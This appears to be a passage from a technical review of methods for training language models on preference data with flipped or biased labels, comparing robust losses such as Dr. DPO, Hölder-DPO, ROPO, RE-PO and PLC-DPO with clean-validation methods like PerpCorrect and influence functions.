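Wu and colleagues illustrate this with two pairs, the second of which is flipped. The model gives the recorded choice a probability of 0.90 in the first pair and 0.37 in the second. They set β′ to 0.1 in this example, but their recommended default of 1 is much gentler. In the table, "pull" is the sample weight times DPO's own gradient weight, σ(−u).

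| | Correct pair | Flipped pair |
|---|---|---|
| Sample weight, β′ = 1 | 1.42 | 0.58 |
| Sample weight, β′ = 0.1 | 2.00 | 0.00 |
| Pull under DPO | 0.10 | 0.63 |
| Pull, β′ = 1 | 0.14 | 0.37 |
| Pull, β′ = 0.1 | 0.19 | 0.00 |

At the default setting, the flipped pair still pulls harder than the correct one, but the balance improves as the model becomes more confident. In the earlier example, where the model favours every better answer by a margin of 3 and 20% of labels are flipped, correct and flipped pairs each have a pull of 0.06. Correct pairs are four times as common, so together they outweigh the flipped ones.

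The main experiment trained Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, on Anthropic's dialogue dataset with up to 40% of the training labels flipped. Reward accuracy is measured against the dataset's own test labels. The win rate is how often GPT-4 preferred the model's answer to the chosen answer in the dataset.

| Method | Accuracy, no added flips | Accuracy, 20% | Accuracy, 40% | Win rate, no added flips | Win rate, 40% |
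|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 63.6% | 61.3% | 55.2% | 54.4% | 49.0% |
| rDPO | 64.4% | 62.5% | 57.1% | 52.2% | 53.5% |
| Dr. DPO | 66.2% | 64.2% | 58.8% | 56.7% | 61.7% |

The accuracy results are consistent. The win rates are harder to trust, since Dr. DPO's win rate rises by five points when 40% of its labels are flipped. Random variation between runs is the most likely reason, and it could also explain other gaps of that size.

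### Hölder-DPO and the pull of an extreme outlier

Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne (2025), in *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment*, set a stricter standard for robustness, based on the influence function from robust statistics. Suppose a small share ε of flipped pairs enters clean training data. The influence function is the rate at which the trained parameters start to change as ε rises from zero.

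A loss is "redescending" if an example's influence on training falls back to zero for the most extreme outliers. For preference pairs, the extreme case is a flipped label on a pair where the model is almost certain of the opposite. DPO is not redescending because its gradient weight, σ(−u), approaches 1 as u becomes more negative. With an assumed flip rate of 20%, the limit is 0.8 for cDPO and 1.33 for rDPO. For IPO, the weight grows without bound.

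Fujisawa and colleagues prove that none of these losses, including Dr. DPO, is redescending. The result for Dr. DPO is hard to reconcile with the sample weights above. Dr. DPO is the logarithm of an average, so whether it is redescending depends on which pairs the average covers. If the average covers only the flipped pairs, the denominator of w shrinks along with the numerator, and the pull remains. In actual training, the average covers the whole dataset, so the many well-fitted pairs keep the denominator large and the pull of an extreme outlier falls to zero.

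Their own method, Hölder-DPO, replaces the logarithm in the DPO loss with powers:

L = −(1 + γ) × [average of σ(u)^γ] + γ × [average of σ(u)^(1+γ)].

The gradient weight of a pair is then proportional to σ(u)^γ σ(−u)², which approaches zero when the model gives the label a probability near 1 or near 0. At the default γ = 2, the weight is largest at u = 0, where the model gives both labels equal probability. The guarantee therefore offers little protection against flipped labels on pairs near that point.

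Hölder-DPO also estimates the share of wrong labels. The idea is that a redescending loss ignores the flipped pairs and so fits only the remaining share, 1 − ε, of the data. Adding a scale factor to the model and solving for its best value gives

estimated correct share = [average of σ(u)] × [average of σ(u)^γ] / [average of σ(u)^(1+γ)].

If the trained model assigns a probability near 1 to 80 out of 100 labels and near 0 to the other 20, all three averages are about 0.8, and so is the estimate. The method then ranks the pairs by σ(u) and flags the lowest 20% as mislabelled.

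The estimate assumes that a model fitted to clean data would give flipped labels almost no probability, a condition Fujisawa and colleagues call tail contamination. Near ties violate this assumption. For a dataset with no flipped labels, in which half the pairs have σ(u) = 0.95 and half are ties at 0.5, the formula with γ = 2 gives an estimate of 15% wrong labels.

The researchers tested the estimator on the film-review task from the rDPO experiments, repeating each run with ten random seeds. It was accurate up to 20% flips and then levelled off. With 40% flips, the result depended heavily on γ:

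| γ | Mean reward | Estimated share of wrong labels | Flagged pairs that were really flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 25% | 64% |
| 2 | 0.94 | 24% | 93% |
| 4 | 0.94 | 31% | 89% |
| 6 | 0.96 | 41% | 83% |
| 8 | 0.95 | 44% | 79% |

At γ = 2, nearly all the flagged pairs were flipped, but they made up only 55% of the flips in the data. On Golden HH, a dialogue dataset with 42,500 training pairs, both the estimate and the flagging were almost perfect. GPT-4 wrote many of that dataset's chosen answers to replace weaker originals, so flipped pairs are probably easy to spot. On OASST1, a multilingual dataset, a 12-billion-parameter model trained with 40% flips had a win rate of 64.7% with Hölder-DPO, 62.0% with Dr. DPO and 60.2% with DPO.

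For Anthropic's original dialogue dataset, with no added flips, the estimate was about 25%. The true figure could be higher, because the same setting gave an estimate of 24% for film reviews when the correct figure was 40%. Ties could also make it lower. When the researchers read flagged pairs, they often found that both answers complied with a harmful request that a model should refuse. Reversing the labels would not fix such pairs.

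### Symmetric losses and certainty

At their default settings, Dr. DPO and Hölder-DPO both amount to minimising a symmetric loss, meaning one for which ℓ(u) + ℓ(−u) is constant. Dr. DPO minimises −log of the average σ(u), which is the same as minimising the average of σ(−u), apart from a rescaling of each batch. For γ = 2, the Hölder-DPO loss on one pair is 2σ(u)³ − 3σ(u)². SymPO (2025) bases preference training directly on symmetric losses.

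Training with a symmetric loss, for which ℓ(u) + ℓ(−u) is constant, does not require knowing the flip rate. When a share ε of labels flips at random, the average loss becomes (1 − ε)ℓ(u) + εℓ(−u), which equals (1 − 2ε)ℓ(u) plus a constant. If ε is below one half, this has the same minimum point as the loss on clean labels.

But minimising a symmetric loss makes the model's preferences extreme. If 60% of people prefer answer A, the loss keeps falling as the model's preference for A approaches 100%. Dr. DPO avoids this only when β′ is above 1, and its ideal margin is then β′/(β′ − 1) times DPO's. In the earlier example, where 20% flips cut the ideal margin from 2.20 to 1.05, setting β′ to 2 raises it to 2.09, while setting β′ to 1 gives no finite ideal margin. So someone still has to choose β′, which plays much the same role as the flip rate in rDPO.

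In December 2025, Xu and colleagues proposed an instance-dependent loss that still uses flip rates but estimates a separate one for each pair. Answer length is one input to these estimates, and it could in principle reveal a directional error that a single rate would miss. Another input is the implicit rewards, which come from the same model whose training the labels may have distorted.

### ROPO: train, filter, repeat

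ROPO, from Liang and colleagues, combines a noise-tolerant loss with removing suspicious pairs. Its loss is a weighted sum of the DPO loss and the symmetric loss σ(−u), which counts α times as much. At the default α = 14, a correct pair with a margin of 3 has a gradient weight of 0.17 and a flipped one 0.39, compared with 0.05 and 0.95 under DPO. Liang and colleagues deliberately include the DPO part, noting that it leads to softer preferences, which might keep a model from discriminating against minorities.

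ROPO alternates training with filtering. After a round of training, it ranks all pairs by loss and sets aside a fixed share ρ with the highest losses, 20% by default. The symmetric part of the loss helps by driving predictions towards 0 or 1. In the earlier 60-to-40 example, the DPO loss reliably separated clean from flipped pairs only when the model was within four percentage points of its optimum, whereas the limit for the symmetric loss is 50 points. On a summarisation dataset, 60% of the pairs that ROPO would discard were flipped, and the other 40% had their original labels. When the researchers trained with DPO and ranked pairs by its loss, only about 34% of the discarded pairs were flipped.

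ROPO reuses the prompts from discarded pairs by having the model write three new answers to each. It then pairs each new answer with each of the two original ones, marks the original as better, and adds the pair with the lowest loss to the data.

The main experiment used two 7-billion-parameter models and three datasets, with 0, 20 or 40% of labels flipped and GPT-4 as the judge. On summarisation with Mistral-7B, 40% flips lowered DPO's win rate against the dataset's chosen summaries from 63.0% to 49.6%, and ROPO's from 79.0% to 75.8%. A test on UltraFeedback shows how much each component contributed:

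| Version (Mistral-7B) | No added flips | 20% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 90.6% | 86.2% | 82.7% |
| ROPO's loss alone | 89.2% | 87.6% | 86.3% |
| With filtering | 89.4% | 88.2% | 88.1% |
| With filtering and new pairs | 91.1% | 88.6% | 87.7% |

Liang and colleagues call filtering the most effective component, but with 40% of preference labels flipped, the loss added 3.7 points and filtering added 1.7. They also take ROPO's 16-point lead on unaltered summarisation data as a sign that the dataset is noisy. The new pairs could also explain the lead, because they train the model directly to prefer the dataset's summaries to its own. In the 2025 conference version, Liang and colleagues report that ROPO also beat its rivals under four more kinds of noise that they describe as practical.

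### RE-PO: estimating how far to trust each label

*RE-PO* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) treats the correctness of each label as a hidden variable and estimates it by expectation-maximisation, a standard procedure that alternates between guessing hidden values and refitting the model to the guesses. The method first appeared under another name in *Robust Preference Optimization* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2025).

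Let ε̂ be the current estimate of an annotator's flip rate. In the first step, Bayes' rule gives the probability c that a label is right:

c = (1 − ε̂)σ(u) / [(1 − ε̂)σ(u) + ε̂σ(−u)].

The second step trains the model on c·ℓ(u) + (1 − c)·ℓ(−u), where ℓ is the DPO loss. It also moves the annotator's estimated flip rate, ε̂, towards the average of 1 − c over their labels. With ε̂ = 0.1, c is 0.9 for a label with a margin of u = 0, and 0.31 for one with u = −3, where the model ranks the other response higher.

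With the DPO loss, training still moves towards the recorded label when c is low, although Cao and colleagues say that a low c reverses its direction. The net push towards the recorded label is c − σ(u), which is always positive while ε̂ is below one half. In the example, the push falls from DPO's 0.95 to 0.26. The resulting gradient is that of UDPO, the loss that limits each label's pull, with the flip rate estimated during training instead of fixed beforehand.

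Cao and colleagues prove that the estimated flip rate converges to the true one if the model's preferences match the true ones exactly and are not all 50–50. This condition assumes that most of the problem is already solved, because anyone who knew the true preferences could work out the error rate by comparing them with the labels.

The practical check is more informative. The researchers treated GPT-4o's labels for UltraFeedback as correct, flipped some of them in copies of the dataset, and trained a half-billion-parameter model. RE-PO's estimates were close to the true rates, both with one simulated annotator and with two of differing quality.

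The main RE-PO experiment added no flipped labels and treated all labels as the work of one annotator. RE-PO improved the results of four preference losses on two models. Applied to DPO, it raised the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 28.5% to 35.5% with Mistral-7B and from 40.8% to 44.1% with Llama-3-8B.

### PLC-DPO: clean, flipped or tied

RE-PO has to assign an exact tie to one side or the other. PLC-DPO, which Cho and colleagues published in August 2026, adds a third category for ties. It standardises each margin by subtracting a running average and dividing by a running standard deviation, then gives the pair three weights that add up to 1. A high standardised margin raises the "clean" weight, a low one raises the "flipped" weight, and one near zero raises the "tied" weight.

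The loss for each pair is a weighted mix of three terms. The clean term is the ordinary DPO loss, the flipped term is the DPO loss with the answers swapped, and the tied term is smallest when the margin is zero. The method uses plain DPO for the first 7% of training. After that, the correction has more influence when one of the three weights is clearly larger than the others.

Unlike RE-PO, this method can train the model against a pair's label. Because it compares each pair's margin with the average, it can treat a pair as flipped when the model agrees with the label but less strongly than usual. In one test with 5% injected flips, "flipped" received the largest weight for 26% of all pairs.

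The main comparison covers 57 combinations of training dataset, model and benchmark. Each figure is an average win rate against DPO trained on the same data, so 50% means no improvement. A reward model did most of the judging.

| Method | UltraFeedback | HH-Golden | Nectar | ORPO-mix | All 57 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| rDPO | 45.4% | 78.9% | 49.2% | 48.1% | 55.5% |
| Dr. DPO | 50.2% | 52.7% | 48.5% | 49.2% | 50.3% |
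| RE-PO | 48.0% | 50.4% | 49.9% | 48.8% | 49.2% |
| ROPO | 59.6% | 39.0% | 34.6% | 48.9% | 46.7% |
| PLC-DPO | 60.7% | 74.3% | 50.6% | 50.2% | 60.5% |

PLC-DPO's lead comes from two of the four datasets. One of them is HH-Golden, whose chosen answers are high-quality replacements, so flipped labels should be rare there and noise correction probably doesn't explain PLC-DPO's 74% win rate. It is also unclear whether the rDPO row refers to the loss from Chowdhury and colleagues, because "rDPO" is credited in the description of the baselines to a paper about controlling answer length.

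The benefit is easier to attribute when the flips are artificial. On Nectar, PLC-DPO's win rate over DPO was 50.0% with the original labels, 56.5% with 20% flips and 72.3% with 30%. ROPO's rose from 25.9% to 69.3% over the same range, which suggests that discarding a fixed fifth of the data hurts performance when few labels are wrong. When the researchers replaced 30% of UltraFeedback pairs with exact ties, PLC-DPO reached 68.5% and RE-PO 51.6%. The third category matters less on ordinary data. Removing it lowered the average over four benchmarks from 59.0% to 57.6%, whereas removing the flipped category lowered it to 51.6%.

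Some of these benchmarks are small. On one with 80 prompts, DPO runs with different random seeds averaged 41% against a reference DPO run, where 50% would be expected. PLC-DPO averaged 66% on the same benchmark, with a standard deviation of seven points.

### Between correcting the loss and cleaning the data

These methods do not fit neatly into either family of defences. Dr. DPO keeps every pair, but at β′ = 0.1 it gives the flipped pair a weight of 0.0002, which has practically the same effect as deleting it. ROPO deletes pairs, but during training rather than before it. PLC-DPO reverses labels by degrees and can treat the same pair differently at every step.

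Hölder-DPO can serve both as a robust loss and as a detector of suspicious pairs. Fujisawa and colleagues trained it on Anthropic's dialogue data, removed the pairs it flagged and started again with other losses. DPO and Dr. DPO both did better on the filtered data than Hölder-DPO did on the original, so in that experiment Hölder-DPO was more useful as a detector than as the final training method.

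### What guided the choice of settings

None of the five methods with published settings requires a clean validation set, but the evidence researchers used to choose or test those settings was often cleaner than the training data.

| Method | Main settings | Evidence on which values work |
|---|---|---|
| Dr. DPO | β′ (default 1) | Reward accuracy on test labels without added flips |
| Hölder-DPO | γ (default 2) | Film-review runs with known rewards and known flips |
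| ROPO | α and the discarded share ρ | A search on each dataset before any flips were added |
| RE-PO | Initial flip rate and speed of updating | Scores on the benchmarks used for the main results |
| PLC-DPO | Two temperatures, strength and confidence of correction, warm-up, averaging rate | Three presets compared on the benchmarks used for the main results |

ROPO is the clearest case of a defence that relies on clean labels. Liang and colleagues tuned it on the unflipped data and used the same settings for the runs with 20% and 40% of labels flipped. A user whose data already has 40% of its labels flipped has no unflipped copy to tune on. The share of data that ROPO discards is also a guess at the noise rate. Liang and colleagues recommend discarding 20% because published noise estimates mostly start at that level, and they list the fixed share as a limitation.

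Benchmark scores also bring in outside judgments, since they use a strong language model or a separate reward model to pick the better answer. RE-PO's results depended heavily on its settings. Its gain over DPO on AlpacaEval 2 was 7.0 points at the chosen settings and between 1.6 and 4.9 points at the seven alternatives. PLC-DPO has more settings but seems less sensitive to them. All 24 variations that Cho and colleagues tried beat DPO, with average win rates from 52.9% to 64.4%. Wu and colleagues found that the best β′ falls as noise rises, so the default β′ is a compromise for users who cannot measure their noise.

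### When a surprising label is right

Every method here assumes that a label to which the model assigns low probability is probably wrong. Even if that is true on average, relying on it can do serious damage in a small part of the data.

Suppose a dataset has 10,000 preference pairs and 10% symmetric label flips. In 9,800 of the pairs, the more detailed answer is better. In the other 200, which concern medical emergencies, the better answer is a short instruction to call an ambulance. Early in training, the model learns to favour detail everywhere. The surprising labels are then the 980 flipped ones among the ordinary pairs and the 180 correct ones among the emergencies. Removing all 1,160 of these pairs leaves only 20 emergency pairs, all with the wrong label, even though 84% of the removed labels were wrong.

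Softer methods lose the same information more gradually. At a margin of −3, a correct emergency pair has a pull of 0.95 under DPO and about 0.06 under Dr. DPO. DPO's heavy weighting of surprising pairs is very harmful when labels are flipped, but it is also how a model learns exceptions.

Liang and colleagues recognise the danger and give the example of a prompt meant to reduce occupational discrimination, which ROPO might discard because of a wrong label. Their remedy is the newly written answers, which keep the prompt in the data but do not restore the original comparison. This remedy may also mark the worse of the two original answers as better than a new one.

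A bias that most annotators share does even more damage. In the earlier example of hurried annotators, the shorter answer, A, should have received 60% of the labels but received 38%. A model trained on these labels learns to favour the longer answer, so the labels for A become surprising. A filter would discard them, even though 36 of every 38 (95%) are unflipped. A symmetric loss would drive the preference for A towards zero, whereas plain DPO would leave it at 38%.

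RE-PO could in principle separate careful annotators from hurried ones, because it estimates a flip rate for each. But it measures reliability by agreement with the model, so if a hurried majority has shaped the model, the careful minority will look unreliable. Cao and colleagues accept something close to this when they aim for a single collective preference and treat legitimate disagreement as noise for that purpose.

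Cho and colleagues tested most directly whether a model ends up confirming its own errors. With 20% of pairs flipped at random, PLC-DPO gave flipped pairs an average "flipped" weight of 0.47 and unflipped pairs 0.20. A randomly chosen flipped pair had a higher weight than a randomly chosen unflipped pair 73% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Extending the plain-DPO phase from 7% to 30% of training left the 73% unchanged and raised the average win rate from 71.0% to 73.6%. Only 1.9% of all correction happened in the first fifth of training. Early sorting mistakes therefore do not seem to compound when flips are random.

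In another test, the "flipped" weight predicted where an independent reward model would disagree with the dataset's labels, with a score of 78% on the same scale. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because two models can share a bias towards long or confident answers.

The least favourable result came when Cho and colleagues flipped labels in what they call hard pairs. At a 5% flip rate, the flipped pairs had an average "flipped" weight of 0.07 and the untouched ones 0.28, so the method discounted the flipped labels less than the rest. Its ranking of the pairs was worse than guessing at 5% and 10%, no better at 20%, and only slightly better at 30%. Perhaps the model already favoured the worse answer on these pairs, so flipping the label made it match the model's error. Cho and colleagues warn that the margin may mislead when the trained model and its frozen starting point share systematic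 errors, and they suggest a longer warm-up or more adaptive calibration. Neither would help if the labels used for the warm-up carry the same bias.

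## Cleaning labels with a small clean validation set

A model that judges its own training data can confirm the errors in it. To avoid this, a separate helper model can judge the data, after starting its training on pairs whose labels someone has checked. Kong, Xu and colleagues (2024) propose such a method, PerpCorrect, in *Perplexity-aware Correction for Robust Alignment with Noisy Preferences*. It uses about 50 clean pairs to find wrong labels, then reverses those labels before the final training run.

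### Scoring a pair by perplexity

PerpCorrect compares how predictable a language model finds the two answers. For a text s made of t tokens (words or pieces of words), the perplexity is

PPL(s) = exp(−(1/t) Σ log π(sᵢ | s₁ … sᵢ₋₁)),

where π(sᵢ | s₁ … sᵢ₋₁) is the probability that the model gives to each token after seeing the ones before it. A perplexity of 4 means that the model gave the tokens a probability of one quarter on (geometric) average. The score of a preference pair is the difference

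PPLDiff = log PPL(x, y⁺) − log PPL(x, y⁻),

where each perplexity covers the prompt and the answer together. If the model has learned to produce the better kind of answer, a correct label gives a negative PPLDiff and a flipped label a positive one. High values therefore signal a flip. The paper's pseudo-code and parts of its text have this inequality backwards, and anyone who implemented them literally would reverse the correct labels and keep the wrong ones.

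Suppose a prompt has 20 tokens with an average negative log-probability of 3. Each answer has 30 tokens, with an average of 1.0 for the chosen answer and 1.5 for the rejected one. The log-perplexities of the prompt and answer together are (60 + 30)/50 = 1.8 for the chosen answer and (60 + 45)/50 = 2.1 for the rejected one, so PPLDiff is −0.3. With the label reversed, it would be +0.3.

PPLDiff resembles DPO's implicit reward margin with the sign changed, but it does not subtract the starting model's log-probabilities, so it also reflects how ordinary each answer's wording is. It also averages over the prompt's tokens, which makes it depend on answer length. Suppose the prompt has 20 tokens with an average negative log-probability of 3.0, and both answers average 1.0. If the chosen answer has 20 tokens and the rejected one has 80, their log-perplexities are 2.0 and 1.4. PPLDiff is then +0.6,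 and the label looks suspicious only because the chosen answer is short.

### What the clean pairs contribute

PPLDiff is almost useless without the clean pairs. On a dialogue dataset with 20% flips, a Llama-2-7B that had not been trained on them produced a single bell curve around zero, with clean and flipped pairs mixed together. Kong and colleagues also computed the average PPLDiff of 14 open models on four public preference datasets. Each model's average across the datasets was between −0.02 and −0.06. On SHP, a dataset built from Reddit answers, every model had a positive average, so the preferred answers were if anything slightly less predictable than the rejected ones.

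Kong and colleagues explain that an unaligned model lacks the preferences needed to tell the two groups apart. That can't be the whole explanation, because seven of the 14 models were chat or instruction-tuned versions, and they did no better. Llama-2-7B averaged −0.040 overall and its chat version −0.037. Perplexity probably depends mainly on wording, topic and length, and only a little on the quality of the answer.

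DPO training on the clean pairs enlarges that small part, and the change carries over to new pairs that differ in the same way. The PPLDiff values then form two overlapping humps. The helper thus learns from the clean pairs which differences between answers matter. It cannot have memorised the suspect labels, because it has not yet trained on them.

### From scores to reversed labels

The whole procedure has five steps:

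1. Train the helper with DPO on the clean pairs. It starts as a copy of the model that will later be aligned.
2. Compute PPLDiff for every pair in the noisy dataset and fit two bell curves to the values.
3. Take the pairs with the lowest values as they are and the pairs with the highest values with their labels reversed. Add both to the clean pairs and train the helper further.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for several rounds, and keep the round in which the two curves overlap least.
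5. Reverse every label whose PPLDiff is above the point where the curves cross, and train the final model on the result.

The fitted density is (1 − ε)·N(μ, σ²) + ε·N(−μ, σ²), where N is a normal distribution and μ is negative. A standard curve-fitting algorithm finds the flip rate ε, the centre μ and the width σ without clean labels. The two curves are mirror images because swapping the answers in a pair changes only the sign of PPLDiff. This mirroring is exact under symmetric flips but fails under content-dependent noise. If annotators mostly flip near ties, for instance, the flipped pairs will lie closer to zero than the fit assumes.

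Setting the two weighted curves equal gives the threshold

τ = σ²/(2|μ|) × log((1 − ε)/ε).

The threshold is above zero whenever fewer than half the labels are flipped. It rises as flips become rarer, so the method then requires stronger evidence of a flip. The table shows the results this threshold would give if the two curves were exactly right.

| Distance of each curve from zero | Flip rate | Flipped labels caught | Correct labels reversed | Wrong labels left |
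|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1σ | 40% | 79% | 11% | 15% |
| 1σ | 20% | 62% | 5% | 11% |
| 2σ | 40% | 97% | 2% | 2% |
| 2σ | 20% | 95% | 1% | 2% |

The method depends on how well the helper separates the two humps, and the extra rounds are meant to widen the gap. The number of borrowed pairs grows by 2% of the dataset per round and reaches 8% in the fifth. For a dataset of 12,000 pairs, that is 960 borrowed pairs, so the 50 clean pairs then make up roughly 5% of the helper's training data.

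This brings back some of the risk of self-confirmation. If the helper misclassifies a pair with high confidence in an early round, training on it moves the pair's PPLDiff further to the wrong side. The overlap between the curves shrinks whichever side a pair moves to, so choosing the round with the smallest overlap would not reveal the mistake.

The area of the overlap also estimates the share of labels that are still wrong after cleaning, and Kong and colleagues use this estimate as rDPO's flip rate. If the curves fit the data well, this helps rDPO's users, who otherwise have to guess the rate or search for it.

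### How many clean pairs are enough

Kong and colleagues varied the size of the clean validation set using Llama-2-7B and Golden HH, the dialogue dataset from the Hölder-DPO experiments. They flipped 40% of the preference labels and measured reward accuracy on test pairs without added flips.

| Clean pairs | Reward accuracy |
|---|---|
| 10 | 81.4% |
| 20 | 88.3% |
| 30 | 94.2% |
| 40 | 94.2% |
| 50 | 95.4% |
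| 100 | 95.4% |
| 200 | 96.0% |

Plain DPO reached 53.2% at the same noise level, so even ten clean pairs undo most of the damage. It takes more than 20 to beat rDPO's 90.5%. Beyond 30 pairs the curve is nearly flat. The gain from 30 to 200 clean pairs amounts to about a dozen of the 654 test pairs, so it is hard to say exactly where the benefit stops.

These numbers probably depend heavily on the dataset. Golden HH is a variant of Anthropic's dialogue data, made to supply high-quality example answers on harmlessness. GPT-4 wrote many of the chosen answers, so a helper may be able to separate them from the rejected ones by recognising GPT-4's style, without learning much about human preferences. A few dozen examples could well be enough to teach it that style. Kong and colleagues also kept only single-turn conversations, which reduced the training set from 42,537 pairs to 12,066.

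Golden HH seems to be much easier than OASST1, which volunteers wrote and ranked. With 10% of labels flipped, plain DPO with phi-2, a small model from Microsoft, had a reward accuracy of 93% on Golden HH and 67% on OASST1. Some of that gap may come from OASST1's 35 languages, but most preference data is more like OASST1 than Golden HH, because the two answers don't differ obviously in quality. PerpCorrect also improved on plain DPO on OASST1, but Kong and colleagues did not repeat the size test there, so the figure of 50 clean pairs comes only from what seems to be the easier dataset.

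These experiments also required no hand-labelling, because the researchers had flipped the labels themselves and knew which pairs they had left clean. They acknowledge that annotating a clean validation set by hand is complex and labour-intensive, list the need for one among the method's limitations, and suggest looking for ways to manage with fewer clean pairs or none.

The other stated limitation is time. On one consumer graphics card, cleaning took about 12 hours and the final training another 12, so the whole process took twice as long as DPO alone. Most of the extra time goes into computing PPLDiff for the entire dataset in every round. Each pass takes about a third as long as a training pass, because it needs no gradients.

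### Measuring a pair's effect on the validation loss

A clean validation set can also serve as a yardstick. Influence functions, which appeared earlier as a test of robust losses, estimate how the loss on such a set would change if one training pair counted slightly more. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, apply them to reward models. The influence of a training pair d is

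I(d) = −∇L_valᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(d).

Here ∇ℓ(d) is the gradient of the pair's loss, and H is the Hessian, a matrix that describes the curvature of the total training loss. The product −H⁻¹∇ℓ(d) is the direction and speed at which the trained parameters would move if the pair were given more weight. Multiplying by ∇L_val, the gradient of the validation loss, converts that movement into a change in the validation loss. A pair with positive influence makes the model worse on the validation set.

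As a simple example, a reward model could have a single parameter θ and score every answer as θ times its length. Training on a pair in which the longer answer won increases θ. If shorter answers win in the validation set, a higher θ raises the validation loss and the pair gets a positive influence, but if longer answers win there, the same pair gets a negative one. This effect on the validation loss is the method's only criterion for a wrong label.

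For a large model, the Hessian is too big to invert. Min and colleagues use an approximation that needs only products between gradients, and they compress each gradient from 160 megabytes to 256 kilobytes. Compressing the gradients of 100,000 pairs took 11 hours, and computing all the influences then took a minute and a half. Once the gradients are stored, trying a different validation set takes little extra computation.

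### Finding biased labels

Min and colleagues tested the method on directional noise, which a correction based on a single flip rate cannot fix. They took 15,000 pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness data and reversed 6.6% of the labels to favour longer answers. In a second dataset, they reversed 4.2% of the labels to favour the more sycophantic answer, the one that flatters or agrees with the user more. They trained a reward model based on Llama-3-8B on each dataset and ranked the pairs by influence.

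The validation set for length bias had 2,629 pairs in which the shorter answer had won, and the one for sycophancy had 171 in which the less sycophantic answer had won. A randomly chosen flipped pair had a higher influence than a randomly chosen unflipped one 80% of the time for length and 71% for sycophancy. Ranking pairs by how little probability the reward model gave their labels put the flipped pair first only 62% and 59% of the time. Training-time methods such as ROPO and RE-PO rely mainly on that probability, so a validation set adds information when the errors are all biased in the same direction.

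An 80% score is not high enough to produce a usable list of errors, because flipped pairs are rare. To catch 80% of the length flips, the detector also has to flag 34% of all other pairs. In a dataset of this size, it would flag about 790 flipped pairs and 4,700 others, so about one in seven flagged pairs is flipped. For sycophancy, the ratio is about one in sixteen.

However, some of those other pairs were mislabelled in the original data. To check, the researchers trained on the original labels. Four people, two of them authors, then judged the 100 pairs with the highest influence and 100 random pairs without seeing the recorded labels.

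| Pairs judged | Mislabelled | Correct | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length, highest influence | 47 | 38 | 15 |
| Length, random | 13 | 69 | 18 |
| Sycophancy, highest influence | 55 | 36 | 9 |
| Sycophancy, random | 33 | 59 | 8 |

The method clearly finds mislabelled pairs in real data. But reversing the 100 top-ranked labels in the length test would correct 47 and make 38 others wrong, a net gain of only nine. Sending the flagged pairs back to an annotator would make better use of the ranking.

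### The content of the validation set

Min and colleagues' two main validation sets contain the original annotators' labels, which nobody verified, selected for cases where the shorter or the less sycophantic answer had won. This selection removes cases of the bias under study, which is why the sets work, but other errors remain.

When the researchers instead used 3,492 pairs in which the longer answer had won, the detection score for length bias fell from 80% to 20%. The ranking was roughly reversed, with biased labels near the bottom and good ones near the top. The complete set, which mixes both kinds of pair, still detected the bias but did worse than the short-answer pairs alone. With 145 short-answer pairs from HelpSteer2, a dataset with different prompts and more recent answers, the score was 62%.

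The size of the validation set mattered much less, with performance levelling off at about 50 pairs for length and 100 for sycophancy. The agreement with PerpCorrect's figure of 50 is suggestive, but in each of these cases the validation set had to capture just one simple contrast, such as that between long and short answers or between GPT-4's answers and weaker ones. A small validation set can miss rare exceptions. In the earlier example, medical emergencies made up 2% of the pairs and called for a short answer where users otherwise wanted detail. A random sample of 50 clean pairs would contain one emergency on average and none at all 36% of the time, so correct emergency labels could easily look harmful.

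How easily flipped labels can be detected also depends on the task. *Detecting labeling bias using influence functions* (2026) applies the method to ordinary classification. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, one threshold flagged almost 90% of the flipped labels and only 0.4% of the others. On CheXpert, a set of chest X-rays, many correctly labelled images also had high scores, so the two groups were much harder to separate. Preference data is probably more like CheXpert.

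### Does the cleaned data train a better model?

Min and colleagues reversed the labels with the highest influence and retrained their reward models. The table shows reward accuracy after they reversed 1.5 times as many labels as they had originally flipped. The "Combined" columns weight the two validation sets by size.

| Training labels | Shorter answer won | Longer answer won | Combined | Less sycophantic won | More sycophantic won | Combined |
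|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With added flips | 49.9% | 44.9% | 47% | 55.6% | 74.0% | 64% |
| After reversal | 64.1% | 38.1% | 49% | 71.9% | 68.0% | 70% |
| No added flips | 58.5% | 41.8% | 49% | 62.6% | 74.0% | 68% |

The researchers emphasise the gains of 14 and 16 points on the targeted sets, but they used the same sets to choose which labels to reverse, so some improvement there was almost guaranteed. Accuracy fell on the opposite sets. When the targeted and opposite sets are combined, the sycophancy result is a real gain of about six points. The length result is hard to interpret because combined accuracy is no better than guessing, even for the reward model trained without added flips.

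In a simulation, they also used influence to correct the annotator's habits instead of individual labels. An "expert" and a "non-expert" scored answers on correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity but weighted these qualities differently. The expert labelled 432 pairs and the non-expert 8,218. By comparing the non-expert's most helpful and most harmful pairs, they estimated better weights for the non-expert, whose agreement with the expert then rose from 73% to about 89%. This works when one consistent habit causes the errors, but it would not help with random mistakes.

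A test with an ordinary validation set was less encouraging. Fein and Aranguiz-Dias (2025), in *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning*, trained a one-billion-parameter reward model on about 8,500 pairs of short summaries. Their validation set was 100 randomly drawn pairs, with no extra checking and no particular bias to target. Removing the 10% of training pairs with the most harmful influence raised the model's accuracy by at most 1.5 percentage points. With 1,000 test pairs, the margin of error is about three points, so the gain could be due to chance. To save computation, the researchers had also removed the original posts from the data, so the reward model could not check whether a summary matched its post.

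### A trained helper as a cheap measure of influence

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*, found that a training pair can also agree too closely with the validation set. (They are a different team from that of *Diverging Preferences*.) They sorted 5,000 training pairs into three equal groups by their influence on 3,000 validation pairs, continued DPO training on each group separately, and tested the resulting models on 300 further pairs.

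Training on the most harmful third made the model worse, as expected. But training on the most helpful third led to overfitting, with the margins of a few test pairs growing very large while those of many others shrank. The middle third gave the steadiest improvement. The researchers conclude that a validation set is an imperfect guide to what people prefer, because its labels are subjective too, and they recommend dropping both extremes. PerpCorrect trains its helper on the extremes, so its later rounds may overfit in the same way.

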